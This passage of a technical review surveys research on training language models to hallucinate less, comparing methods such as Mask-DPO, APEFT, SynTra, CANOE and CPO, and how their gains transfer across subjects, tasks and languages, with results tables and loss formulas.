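The team compared two filters for step 3. The external filter is MiniCheck, a trained classifier that compares each claim with the Wikipedia article. The internal filter uses the model's own beliefs through a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the list of numbers that a middle layer produces as the model reads a claim. The team trained the probe to predict from these numbers whether MiniCheck would accept the claim. The probe's training data covered 151 to 250 people, titles or terms per subject, none of which appeared in the main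 training or the test.

The internal filter worked better, even though it left more false claims in the training data. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 29.6% to 69.5% with the external filter and to 76.6% with the internal one. Training on Wikipedia text itself raised the share to only 54.9%. The team attributes this to the many facts in Wikipedia that the model hasn't learned, arguing that imitating such text trains the model to make claims about unfamiliar things.

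The team then tested each model on the other two subjects. A rise in the share of supported claims is the same as a fall in the share of unsupported ones, so the transfer ratio follows directly. For Mistral trained on medical terms and tested on biographies, it is

$$\frac{56.8 - 29.6}{76.6 - 29.6} = \frac{27.2}{47.0} \approx 0.58$$

In the opposite direction, from biographies to medical terms, the ratio is $(53.6 - 34.6)/(68.8 - 34.6) = 19.0/34.2 \approx 0.56$. The table gives the percentage of claims that are supported for all twelve combinations, using the internal filter.

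| Model | Tested on | Before training | After training on the same subject | After training on another subject | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Biographies | 29.6% | 76.6% | 68.6% (plots) | 0.83 |
| Mistral | Biographies | 29.6% | 76.6% | 56.8% (medical) | 0.58 |
| Mistral | Plots | 13.6% | 70.9% | 59.7% (biographies) | 0.80 |
| Mistral | Plots | 13.6% | 70.9% | 54.1% (medical) | 0.71 |
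| Mistral | Medical | 34.6% | 68.8% | 53.6% (biographies) | 0.56 |
| Mistral | Medical | 34.6% | 68.8% | 52.0% (plots) | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 | Biographies | 31.6% | 65.9% | 55.2% (plots) | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 | Biographies | 31.6% | 65.9% | 49.2% (medical) | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 | Plots | 47.4% | 59.2% | 53.2% (biographies) | 0.49 |
| Llama 2 | Plots | 47.4% | 59.2% | 46.4% (medical) | −0.08 |
| Llama 2 | Medical | 33.2% | 65.1% | 49.2% (biographies) | 0.50 |
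| Llama 2 | Medical | 33.2% | 65.1% | 45.2% (plots) | 0.38 |

Most ratios lie between about 0.4 and 0.8. The experiment can't establish that biographies and plots are more similar to each other than to medicine, because the training answers differed in length between subjects, and the biography set covered 7,207 people while the medical set covered only 500 terms.

The one negative ratio comes from Llama 2, which got slightly worse at plots after training on medical terms. The drop was larger with the external filter, where the share of supported claims fell from 47.4% to 38.2% and the model refused to answer 36% of the time. Llama 2 was already fairly good at plots, so its score had less room to rise and more room to fall than in the other tests.

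### How much of this is just shorter answers?

Mistral's biographies contained 63 claims on average before training and about 9 after training on medical terms. Multiplying by the shares of supported claims gives roughly 19 supported claims per biography before training and 5 after. The trained model makes far fewer errors, but it also leaves out roughly 70% of the correct information that the untrained model gave. Refusals also remove information, since Mistral trained on plots has the best cross-subject score for biographies in the table but refused to write 44.5% of them.

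Newman and colleagues used a random filter to test for the effect of length, since a model that says less can limit itself to the facts it is most likely to get right. The random filter keeps as many claims as the other filters, regardless of whether they are true. Training Mistral on randomly filtered biographies raised its score on biographies from 29.6% to 53.4%, half of the full gain. The random filter accounted for about a fifth of the gain for medical terms and about two thirds for plots.

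The team used this control only when the training and test subjects were the same. The cross-subject results do not include the right comparison for the 56.8% in the table, which would be a model trained on randomly filtered medical definitions and tested on biographies.

The random-filter model for the *test* subject can serve as a makeshift control. If its score replaces the untrained model's as the baseline, the ratio from medical terms to biographies drops from 0.58 to $(56.8 - 53.4)/(76.6 - 53.4) \approx 0.15$, while the ratio from biographies to medical terms drops only from 0.56 to 0.45. These figures are crude, since the control models saw the test subject in training and wrote answers of different lengths, but they show how much the ratio depends on the baseline.

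Some of the transfer seems to be real. Models trained on a different subject beat the makeshift control in eleven of the twelve combinations. The most convincing case is Llama 2 on medical terms. After training on biographies, 49.2% of its claims were supported and its definitions averaged 28 claims, compared with 41.2% and 13.5 claims after training on randomly filtered medical definitions. Since the more accurate definitions were also longer, brevity can't explain their accuracy.

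So the ratios near one half are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. VERI-DPO, the clinical method, guards against this problem during training by scoring summaries partly on their number of supported claims, while the cross-subject experiments mostly only measure it afterwards.

### Training only on the sentences that deserve it

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a flaw in ordinary DPO. The better answer in a preference pair usually contains some false sentences, which DPO makes more likely, and the worse answer usually contains some true ones, which DPO makes less likely. Like the SALT loss, Mask-DPO trains only on the relevant parts of the text, but it selects sentences based on whether they are true, while SALT selects words based on whether they differ between the two texts.

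A checker called ANAH-v2 labels every sentence as correct or hallucinated. Let $C_w$ be the correct sentences in the better answer and $F_l$ the false sentences in the worse one. As in DPO, let $h(s)$ be the log-ratio for a sentence $s$, given the question and the sentences before it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = \text{average over all pairs of } -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{s \in C_w} h(s) \;-\; \beta \sum_{s \in F_l} h(s)\Big)$$

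Mask-DPO uses the DPO loss but leaves out some sentences, including false ones in the better answer. If the better answer has three true sentences and one false one, each with a log-ratio of $+0.5$, ordinary DPO adds all four to get 2.0, so making the false sentence even more likely would lower the loss. Mask-DPO adds only the three true ones to get 1.5, so the false sentence has no effect.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions. They tested it on 177 questions about other topics from the same collection and on 183 biography questions, a type that was not in the training data. They also used FActScore, another claim-by-claim measure of factual precision.

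| Test | Judge | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new topics | ANAH-v2 | 49.19% | 77.53% |
| Same collection, new topics | FActScore | 19.43% | 25.56% |
| Biographies | FActScore | 30.29% | 39.39% |

The paper's abstract reports the 28-point gain alongside the 9-point gain on biographies, but the two figures come from different judges. Their ratio therefore does not show that only about a third of the benefit carried over. Measured by FActScore, the gain was 6 points on the original collection and 9 on biographies, so none of it was lost. The 28-point figure comes from ANAH-v2, which also chose the training pairs, and this probably inflates it. Calculating a transfer ratio would require a model trained on biographies, and the team did not train one.

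Length is a problem here too. The number of correct facts per biography fell by a little over a quarter, from 16.8 to 12.2, while the number of incorrect facts fell by about half, from 31.6 to 15.2. That is a decent trade-off. FactTune, an earlier DPO method run for comparison, scored 37.97% on biographies and kept 15.9 correct facts. Most people would probably prefer FactTune's biographies, although it has an advantage because its training pairs were chosen using FActScore.

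### More topics help more than more questions

If a team can afford a fixed number of training questions, should it ask several about each topic or spread them widely? Gu and colleagues tried both:

| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.04% | 69.03% |
| 5,364 | 71.56% | 73.03% |
| 8,046 | 77.53% | 77.53% |

Spreading the questions over more topics was better by 4 points with the smallest set and by 1.5 with the middle one. With the full set, the two strategies are identical. All these scores come from ANAH-v2 and from the original collection of questions. They suggest that breadth helps a model with new topics of a familiar kind, but this comparison did not test whether it also helps with a new kind of task.

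To explain the finding, the team hypothesises that models store topics as points in a network, with related topics close together. On this account, a hallucination happens when the model mixes up a topic with one of its neighbours, for instance by giving one chemist's birthplace to another. Training on a topic sharpens the boundary between it and its neighbours, which also reduces hallucinations about the neighbours. Training on more topics would then bring more of the network close to something in the training data.

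In one of two experiments that tested this idea, the team measured how close each training topic was to the test topics, then trained separate models on the near half and the far half. When the team measured distance with Llama's own internal representations, the model trained on the near half scored 73.4% and the one trained on the far half scored 68.9%. With other models' representations, the gap was below 1 point, about the same as between two random halves. A second model, InternLM2-7B, showed the same pattern with a smaller gap of 2.4 points. This fits the claim that each model relates topics to one another in its own way.

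The untrained model scored 49.2%. Training on near topics raised its score by 24 points, and training on distant topics raised it by about 20. The similarity between training and test topics therefore accounts for only a small part of the gain, as would be expected if training changed the model's behaviour in general.

The second experiment is less persuasive. The team sampled up to 256 answers per question, kept the most factual one, and compared the model before and after training. They reasoned that if training only made good answers more common, an untrained model with enough attempts would catch up. It did not, so they concluded that training had changed the model's internal knowledge. But the gap narrowed from 23 points with one attempt to 13 with 256. A gap could also persist because training made the model more cautious in every answer without changing what it knows.

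### When the form of the task changes too

An older study reached a gloomier conclusion. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 on about 2,750 preference pairs each, all of them biographies of famous people. They then tested the models on new biographies and on three other tasks:

- open-ended requests, such as explaining what a company does;
- questions with a false premise, such as why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize);
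- short factual questions, such as which languages an actor spoke as a child.

The table shows the results for DPO. The columns marked "with single facts" refer to the team's remedy, which comes up below.

| Test | Llama 2 before | DPO | DPO with single facts | Llama 3 before | DPO | DPO with single facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1% | 87.4% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 91.9% | 90.7% |
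| Open-ended requests | 60.4% | 62.4% | 63.7% | 69.1% | 72.3% | 69.5% |
| False premises | 23.0% | 36.2% | 39.0% | 82.9% | 56.0% | 67.3% |
| Short questions | 68.1% | 65.1% | 69.6% | 74.3% | 70.2% | 77.3% |

The team also tried four alternatives to DPO. In the worst case, Llama 3's average over the four tests fell by 8.5 points.

These averages combine small gains on tasks that resemble writing a biography with losses on tasks that have a different form, and the pattern is fairly clear. Both models improved a little on open-ended requests, which cover other subjects but still ask for several paragraphs of facts. Llama 3's answers contained more correct facts than before (29.2 against 27.0) and fewer wrong ones, so brevity does not explain the gain. Both models got worse at short questions, and Llama 3 accepted false premises much more often. A biography request never contains a false premise,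 so training on biographies does not teach a model to challenge one. That can't fully explain the result, however, because Llama 2 improved on the same test after very similar training.

This partly explains why Yuan's team and Newman's team disagree. Biographies, plots and medical definitions differ in subject, but all three are factual texts about a named thing, so the models in that experiment never had to do a different kind of task.

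Yuan and colleagues proposed another explanation. They asked whether training had changed the models too little on new tasks ("under-alignment") or in the wrong way ("over-alignment"). For each word the trained Llama 2 wrote, they checked how highly the original model would have ranked it in the same place, and counted the word as shifted if the original model ranked it lower. Shifted words were almost three times as common in biographies as in answers to open-ended requests. They concluded that the main problem is under-alignment, because outside biographies the model still writes much as it did before training.

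That explanation is reasonable for the small gains on open-ended requests, but it doesn't fit the false-premise results. A model that behaves almost as before can't lose 27 points, so training must have changed behaviour that it should have preserved, at least in Llama 3.

The proposed remedy, APEFT, adds training on single facts. It splits the biographies into sentences that each contain one fact, then asks the model several times whether each fact is true. If the model contradicts itself, APEFT turns the correct and incorrect answers into a preference pair, to focus training on facts that the model half knows.

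Adding about 2,000 of these pairs raised the average score in most cases. For Llama 3, most of the improvement came on false premises, where its score rose from 60% to 92% with one of the alternatives to DPO. On open-ended requests, the single-fact pairs lowered its score with all five training methods. Judging whether a statement is true is much more like spotting a false premise than writing three paragraphs about a company. The extra pairs may have helped mainly by adding a second type of task to the training data.

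As the team added more ordinary biography pairs, scores on biographies and open-ended requests soon levelled off, and scores on short questions fell sharply. In the study by Gu's team, however, scores were still rising at 2,682 topics. The studies differ in many ways, but one plausible reason for the contrast is that celebrity biographies become repetitive sooner than questions on thousands of topics.

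### From lists of names to clinical reports

The training task can also be entirely artificial. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (Jones, Palangi and colleagues, 2023), the model is given a long list of random names and has to return, for example, the first five whose first name starts with E. Any name that is not on the list is a hallucination, so a simple program can check the answer perfectly. Two 13-billion-parameter models, Orca and Vicuna, gave exactly the right answer less than 1% of the time.

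The method, SynTra, trains a string of numbers at the end of the system message, the standing instruction the model receives before each request, without changing the model's weights. Training also penalises any change in the model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions. The team then tested the result on three realistic tasks, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. The figures are the shares of answers with at least one unsupported statement.

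| Model | Method | Answers from search results | Meeting summaries | Clinical reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Original model | 12.2% | 18.1% | 47.0% |
| Orca | SynTra | 10.5% | 15.8% | 28.6% |
| Orca | Fine-tuning all weights | 19.6% | 28.0% | 47.0% |
| Vicuna | Original model | 26.2% | 31.4% | 50.2% |
| Vicuna | SynTra | 24.6% | 33.3% | 42.3% |
| Vicuna | Fine-tuning all weights | 21.1% | 29.4% | 50.5% |

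Training Orca to pick names from a list cut the share of its clinical reports with hallucinations by more than a third. The reports lost little detail. The number of medical terms that also appeared in the doctor's conversation with the patient fell by 1.4%, while the number that did not appear there fell by 19%. The other gains were small, and Vicuna's meeting summaries got slightly worse.

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the name task more successfully, but its results were erratic. It made Orca worse at two of the three tasks. Without the reading-comprehension questions to stabilise it, Vicuna hallucinated in 66% of its clinical reports and left out almost every medical term used in the conversation. Jones and colleagues found that one likely cause is the absence of line breaks in correct answers to the name task. A fine-tuned model may learn to avoid line breaks and then stop abruptly where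 a list should begin.

A more recent method, CANOE, gets larger and steadier gains from a similar idea. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 short questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. Some passages contain false statements, so the model can answer those questions correctly only by following the text instead of its memory.

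For each question, the model writes a full answer and then a short one of a few words. Reinforcement learning rewards the short answer if it matches the known solution. The full answer is harder to check, so the team tests it indirectly by replacing the passage with the full answer and asking the question again. If the model can still find the right short answer, the full answer earns a reward.

Summaries improved even though none of the training questions asked for one. The share of news summaries with no unsupported statements, as judged by MiniCheck, rose from 64.2% to 74.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 63.4% to 72.4% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Text simplification and long answers to questions also improved. This measure favours short texts, because a single unsupported statement fails the whole text, but GPT-4o's ratings of overall quality rose too.

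Two comparisons in the same study show that this kind of transfer can easily fail. SFT on the same 10,000 questions made both models less faithful on all three long tasks. When the team rewarded only the short answers, the model copied fragments of the source text when asked for a summary. Its average quality rating dropped to 23.5, compared with 64.3 for the untrained model and 79.7 for the full method. A model that learns a narrow task by imitation or from a narrow reward seems to learn the format of the answers along with the habit of checking the text, and this format makes its output on other tasks worse.

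### Training on summaries and testing on other tasks

Si and colleagues also ran the experiment that is perhaps closest to the clinical question. They trained models on news summaries alone, using SCOPE, an earlier preference-training method for improving faithfulness.

| Fully supported outputs | Llama-3-8B before | After | Qwen-2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 64.2% | 70.3% | 63.4% | 68.3% |
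| Text simplification | 77.1% | 80.3% | 57.8% | 72.0% |
| Long answers from a passage | 58.5% | 59.8% | 61.2% | 63.2% |

Qwen and Llama both became more faithful on tasks they had not trained for, although most of the gains were smaller than on summaries. But on short-answer questions where the passage contradicted common knowledge and the model had to follow the passage, Qwen's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 47.9%, while Llama's rose from 58.2% to 64.6%. As with Yuan's biographies, changing from long to short answers made the outcome unpredictable.

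Style can also carry over from one subject to another. *Can one size fit all?* (DeLucia and Dredze, 2025) tested summarisers trained on news, scientific papers or online conversations on the other kinds of text. The models had ordinary summarisation training, with no step to improve factuality. A model trained on scientific papers inserted citations into its summary of a Reddit discussion, and a model trained on news pulled out quotations. A model trained on hospital records might similarly add a section on follow-up care to its summary of a legal document.

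Models trained on conversations scored 18% higher for factual consistency with the source when tested on other subjects than when tested on conversations. Models trained on news or science scored 7% lower on other subjects than on their own. I'm reluctant to read much into these numbers because human-written summaries of scientific papers scored 0.55 on the automatic metric, while model-written ones scored 0.78, so the metric may be measuring something other than accuracy.

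### A habit can transfer where knowledge cannot

Many of these differences are easier to understand when faithfulness is separated from world factuality. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same kind of text. It used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if every factual sentence in an answer had support and 0 otherwise. The 4,000 training prompts included questions with and without a source document. The tests included biographies that the model wrote either from a supplied Wikipedia article or from memory.

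| Biographies with no unsupported sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with the article | 17.4% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, from memory | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the article | 22.4% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, from memory | 0.0% | 4.3% |

Both models improved a great deal at writing biographies when they were given the article. From memory, Qwen got worse, and DeepSeek gained 4 points while its biographies shrank from 14 claims to 6. The team's explanation is that the models don't know enough about the people, and this training can't teach them. The scoring is also very strict, since one wrong date fails a whole biography. Similarly, CANOE made models much better at following a passage, but their accuracy on questions without a passage stayed about the same.

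Yuan's team found weak results on questions that models answered from memory. Clinical summarisation works from a document, so these results may understate how well factuality alignment generalises in summarisation.

Newman's models improved on new subjects without any source text, probably because they had learned to say less when unsure. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) show this more directly in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on a wide range of real requests to chatbots. An answer earned a reward of 1 if nothing in it contradicted documents from a web search, and 0 otherwise.

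Hallucinations in long answers, including biographies, fell by 39.3%. Wrong answers fell by 44.4% on a set of short questions about little-known facts and by 21.7% on a set about graduate-level science, mostly because the model said "I don't know" more often. When the team told it to guess instead, it was about as accurate as before training. So training had added little knowledge, but the model had become better at identifying which questions it could answer correctly. Research on models' internals could test whether they contain a general signal of this kind.

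### The price of caution, and how to lower it

Strict rewards can make a model produce fewer claims and perform worse on tasks that have little to do with hallucination. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the strict reward cut the average number of claims per answer from 16.0 to 11.7 for Qwen and from 19.4 to 8.6 for DeepSeek. Judges preferred Qwen's creative writing to a fixed competitor's 10.8% of the time, down from 20.8%. On a benchmark that scores answers against a checklist of requirements, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 6.4% to 1.7%.

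The team's solution was to pay the model for completeness as well. For each training question, language models wrote a list of points that a good answer should cover. The new reward was

$$0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,R$$

where $G$ is the strict reward, $C$ is a score between 0 and 1 for covering the listed points, and $R$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. A thorough answer with one unsupported sentence now earns something instead of nothing. With this reward, Qwen's share of fully supported answers rose only from 21.4% to 27.3%, against 41.2% with the strict reward. In exchange, it made more claims than before training and did better on both of the unrelated tests.

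The web-search reward was also all-or-nothing, yet the number of correct claims in long answers stayed nearly the same, probably because it penalised only contradictions. It did not penalise true statements that the search failed to confirm, whereas the strict reward treated every unsupported sentence as a failure. The team also stopped training if any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%. Across six benchmarks, the reasoning model that Chen and colleagues trained for long factual answers reduced its hallucination rate by 23.1 percentage points while its answers became 23% more detailed. Factuality training often makes models say less, but evidently it doesn't have to.

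The data may matter as much as the reward. The web-search study used requests from many kinds of users, so its model could not lower its error rate just by learning the conventions of one type of text. Most clinical training sets contain one type of document from one hospital. In that respect they resemble the celebrity biographies, which gave small gains on similar tasks and unpredictable results on different ones. A hospital model would have the advantage of working from a source text. It would probably be somewhat more faithful when summarising a lease, but much less dependable when answering a short question about it.

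## Experiments across languages

The effects of training usually persist, at least in part, when the language changes but the subject stays the same. However, few multilingual experiments count hallucinations; most measure puzzle-solving or general preference. The clearest result on hallucination comes from machine translation.

### How large is the gap between languages?

A model can do much worse in Icelandic than in English even when it is given a text containing the answer. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, gave five models a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appears in it word for word. To detect hallucinations, they had GPT-5-mini write false but plausible answers in each language, then trained a classifier to spot the altered words. The table shows the share of answers in which the classifier flagged any text.

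| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Some of this gap may come from the classifier. Thoresen and Smart warn that it could raise more false alarms in languages with little text to train on. They report its accuracy only for Danish and German, and it was about 90% in both. Every model still did worse in Danish than in German, so that part of the gap is probably real. The Icelandic figures are harder to trust because the classifier's accuracy in Icelandic isn't reported.

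*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) examined long factual answers from six model families in 30 languages. After adjusting for length, it found no clear link between a language's hallucination rate and how much text is available online in that language. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, did find differences between high- and low-resource languages when models wrote biographies in 19 languages. The results may differ because of the tasks or the detectors, and nobody seems to have run both set-ups on the same models.

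The widest gap comes from questions about Singaporean culture. *CCL-XCoT* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B gave hallucination-free answers 85% of the time in English, 50% in Malay, 42% in Chinese and 24% in Tamil. To count as hallucination-free, an answer must be complete as well as correct. For example, when the question is what Singapore's "Kampong Spirit" is and where it came from, an accurate explanation that leaves out the origins fails. Some of the 76% of Tamil answers that failed therefore contain no false statement.

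Absolute error rates can also mislead when the test has no English version. On *HalluScore* (2026), a set of Arabic questions that tend to provoke hallucinations, Claude Sonnet gave factually wrong answers 36% of the time and OpenAI's o3 more than 80%, but the questions may be hard in any language.

Facts learned in one language do not automatically become available in another. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested this by removing every Persian mention of certain entities from a model's further training, so that the model could learn about them only from English. The transfer score into Persian was 39.9%, which suggests that most of the English knowledge did not transfer. This matters less for summarisation, where the source text supplies the facts, but the model still has to interpret that text correctly.

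### Fewer hallucinated translations, even in new languages

The most direct test of whether factuality training carries over to other languages comes from translation. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) fine-tuned ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Llama 2. They used translations from English into Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese, then tested the model on French, Italian and Spanish.

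Serious hallucinations are rare in translation, so the team had to search for them:

1. The model translates millions of English news sentences.
2. A detector, BLASER 2.0-QE, rates how similar each translation is in meaning to its source, on a scale from 1 to 5. A rating of 2.5 or lower counts as a hallucination.
3. The model writes 40 new translations of each sentence that failed, and a second similarity measure picks the best one.
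4. If the new translation passes the detector, it becomes the better output of a preference pair, and the hallucinated one becomes the worse output.

This procedure yielded about 16,600 pairs and needed no human annotators. The training method was contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a relative of DPO. In its basic form, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = \text{average over all pairs of } -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

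The first term widens the gap in likelihood between the two translations, as in DPO but without a reference model. The second is ordinary SFT on the better translation, to keep that translation from becoming less likely, as can happen with DPO.

In the five training languages, the share of hallucinated translations fell by 96%, from 0.127% to 0.005%. The table shows the results for the three new languages.

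| From English into | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.164% | 0.007% | 96% |
| French | 0.399% | 0.077% | 81% |
| Italian | 0.256% | 0.007% | 97% |
| Average | 0.273% | 0.030% | 89% |

An automatic measure of general translation quality hardly changed. Nobody trained a model on these three languages, so the transfer ratio is unknown. If such training had also cut hallucinations by 96%, the ratio would be about 0.93.

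This result is impressive but narrow. French, Italian and Spanish are well-resourced European languages, and the errors were obvious. Depending on the language, 58% to 86% of the original hallucinations were translations that got stuck repeating a phrase. A model can stop repeating phrases in any language without learning to check facts. When Tang and colleagues used a stricter threshold that also caught milder errors, the reduction in hallucinations in the five training languages fell from 96% to 75%. An invented ultrasound result in an otherwise accurate summary would be milder still, and might barely lower a similarity score.

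The team also tried each part of the loss alone. The figures are counts of hallucinations in translations of about half a million sentences.

| From English into | Before | Preference term only | SFT term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 10 | 216 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 5 | 124 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 72 | 441 | 37 |
| Russian | 186 | 83,836 | 127 | 2 |
| Chinese | 2,178 | 174 | 931 | 73 |

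With the preference term alone, one model improved greatly in four languages but collapsed in Russian. Tests in only German and Chinese would have missed this failure. A team that adapts a clinical method should therefore test every language it plans to use, including those in the training data.

### News summaries and general preference

*CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) looks closer to the clinical problem because its tests include summarisation. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 preference pairs, 100 for each of eight languages. Each pair contained a raw machine translation of an English sentence and a human-corrected version. The team tested the model on XL-Sum, a collection of BBC news articles with summaries, in six languages that appeared in the pairs, counting English, and in three that did not.

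The method modifies DPO. It drops the reference model and adds a ratio:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}} = \text{average of } -\log \sigma\left(\beta\big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big] + \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{\log \pi(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The stated purpose of the ratio is to give clear preferences more influence than ambiguous ones and to correct for languages in which the same sentence splits into more tokens. As printed, however, the ratio falls as the better output becomes more likely, because both logarithms are negative. With log-probabilities of −30 for the better output and −40 for the worse one, the ratio is 0.75. If the better output's log-probability rises to −20, the ratio drops to 0.5. The first term still rewards this increase, but the added term works against it.

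GPT-4o compared the new model's summaries with the original model's. The new model won more than half of the comparisons in most languages and did best in Spanish, which was not a training language, with 64%. The test used only 50 articles per language, so 64% is 32 wins. If the two models were equally good, a result that high would still appear in at least one of eight languages in about one experiment out of four.

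The comparison did not measure faithfulness. The judge was told to look for a summary that was in the right language, answered the request, made factual sense and read fluently. It was not told to check each statement against the article, so a fluent summary with an invented detail could win. On a separate test of general conversation, scores in French, Spanish and Japanese rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points out of 10, although none of them was a training language. The score in German, which was a training language, fell by 0.36. The experiment offers some evidence that preference training can help in new languages, but very little evidence about hallucination.

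### Learning puzzles in one language and solving them in another

The best measurements of transfer across languages come from a study unrelated to factuality. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO, the algorithm that Jhaveri's team applied to clinical notes, to train nine small models on logic, arithmetic and other puzzles. The team trained each model separately in 11 languages and tested every resulting model in all of them.

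Unlike most other studies, this one also measures the gain from training in the test language, so the gain from training in English can be expressed as a fraction of it. The table compares the two gains on puzzles of the same types as in training, in percentage points averaged over the nine models.

| Test language | Gain after training in English | Gain after training in the test language | Transfer ratio |
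|---|---|---|---|
| German | 22.9 | 26.4 | 0.87 |
| French | 21.8 | 25.6 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 22.7 | 27.5 | 0.83 |
| Japanese | 21.5 | 26.8 | 0.80 |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 27.5 | 0.75 |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 | 0.74 |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 | 0.61 |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 | 0.54 |

English was often not the best language to train in. Training in Spanish, for instance, raised French scores by 24.6 points, almost as much as training in French did.

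The gains were much smaller on types of puzzle that the models had not trained on, but the language of training mattered less. English training raised German scores by 8.7 points, as much as German training did. In French, Spanish and Japanese, English training and training in the target language also produced nearly equal gains. Perhaps part of what a model learns is how to read a familiar puzzle in a particular language, which doesn't help when the puzzle changes, while the rest is more general and depends less on the language.

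The team also varied the language in which the models reasoned before answering. It gave correct answers a bonus for reasoning in English in one set of runs, and for reasoning in the language of the question in another. Reasoning in English was better by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model, and the advantage was largest for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. Such a loss is small enough to accept if a Japanese doctor needs to read the reasoning behind a summary.

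These averages hide serious failures. With certain combinations of model and training language, scores fell sharply on other tasks in other languages, even while they rose elsewhere. Dobler and colleagues therefore recommend broad testing, and the Russian translations also support this.

Puzzles are also an easy case, since a program can check the answer in any language. Factuality training usually depends on a checker that must read the text, so the reward may be less accurate in Swahili than in English. The artificial tasks from the previous section, such as picking names from a list, largely avoid this problem because the same program could check them in Swahili.

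### Using English judgements to train for other languages

Where a language has no good checker, researchers can try to reuse an English one. Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation*, did this with an older generation of models. Their metric, mFACT, transfers the judgement of English checkers by translation:

1. Four English metrics score pairs of news articles and summaries. Two of them look for distortions of the article and two for unsupported additions.
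2. The team averages the scores and keeps the most and least faithful pairs.
3. Google's translation service translates these pairs into Chinese, Spanish, French, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese.
4. A small multilingual model learns to tell the two groups apart in each language.

On translated test data, mFACT recognised 95% of the faithful summaries, while a version trained only on the untranslated English pairs recognised 28%. Their correlations with human preferences were almost the same, at 0.45 and 0.44. The translated test data came from the same process as mFACT's training data, which probably gave mFACT an advantage that disappeared on real summaries.

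The team then trained a summariser on English examples weighted by their faithfulness scores, instead of deleting the unfaithful ones. An example with a score of 0.9 counted three times as much as one with 0.3. Next they combined the summarising skill learned in English with components trained on text in each target language. They used no summaries in those languages for training.

| Score on mFACT | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
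|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 39.6 | 43.2 |
| Spanish | 21.9 | 23.8 |
| Hindi | 28.4 | 28.5 |
| Turkish | 33.2 | 34.9 |
| Vietnamese | 36.6 | 38.3 |
| French | 38.7 | 36.8 |
| Average | 33.1 | 34.3 |

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the clinical question, because the team applied the pressure towards faithfulness only in English and measured faithfulness in other languages. The average gain was about one point, and French got worse. Human readers preferred the weighted model's summaries in all six languages, but they saw only nine articles per language and their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.28). The summaries also contained more new phrasing than before, so the gain in faithfulness did not come from copying.

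Qiu and colleagues also found a disadvantage of cross-language training. They compared summarisers trained on only 1,000 English examples with summarisers first trained on a large set in another language. The extra training brought the summaries closer to the reference summaries. But when the team updated the whole model, the share of names and other entities that did not appear in the article rose from 16.8% to 41.5%. The model trained on only 1,000 examples may have looked faithful because it had learned little beyond copying. When the team updated only small added components, the share rose only slightly, from 33.3% to 35.1%.

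A more recent method uses an English judge without translating its judgements. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had a model write 64 answers to each of about 20,000 prompts in seven European languages. The judge, a reward model that scores general quality, then ranked the answers. It was trained only on English preferences, but its underlying model was multilingual.

The highest-scoring answer becomes the better output of a preference pair. The worse output is the answer whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average for that prompt. For example, if the scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, the worse output is the answer with the score closest to 4. DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

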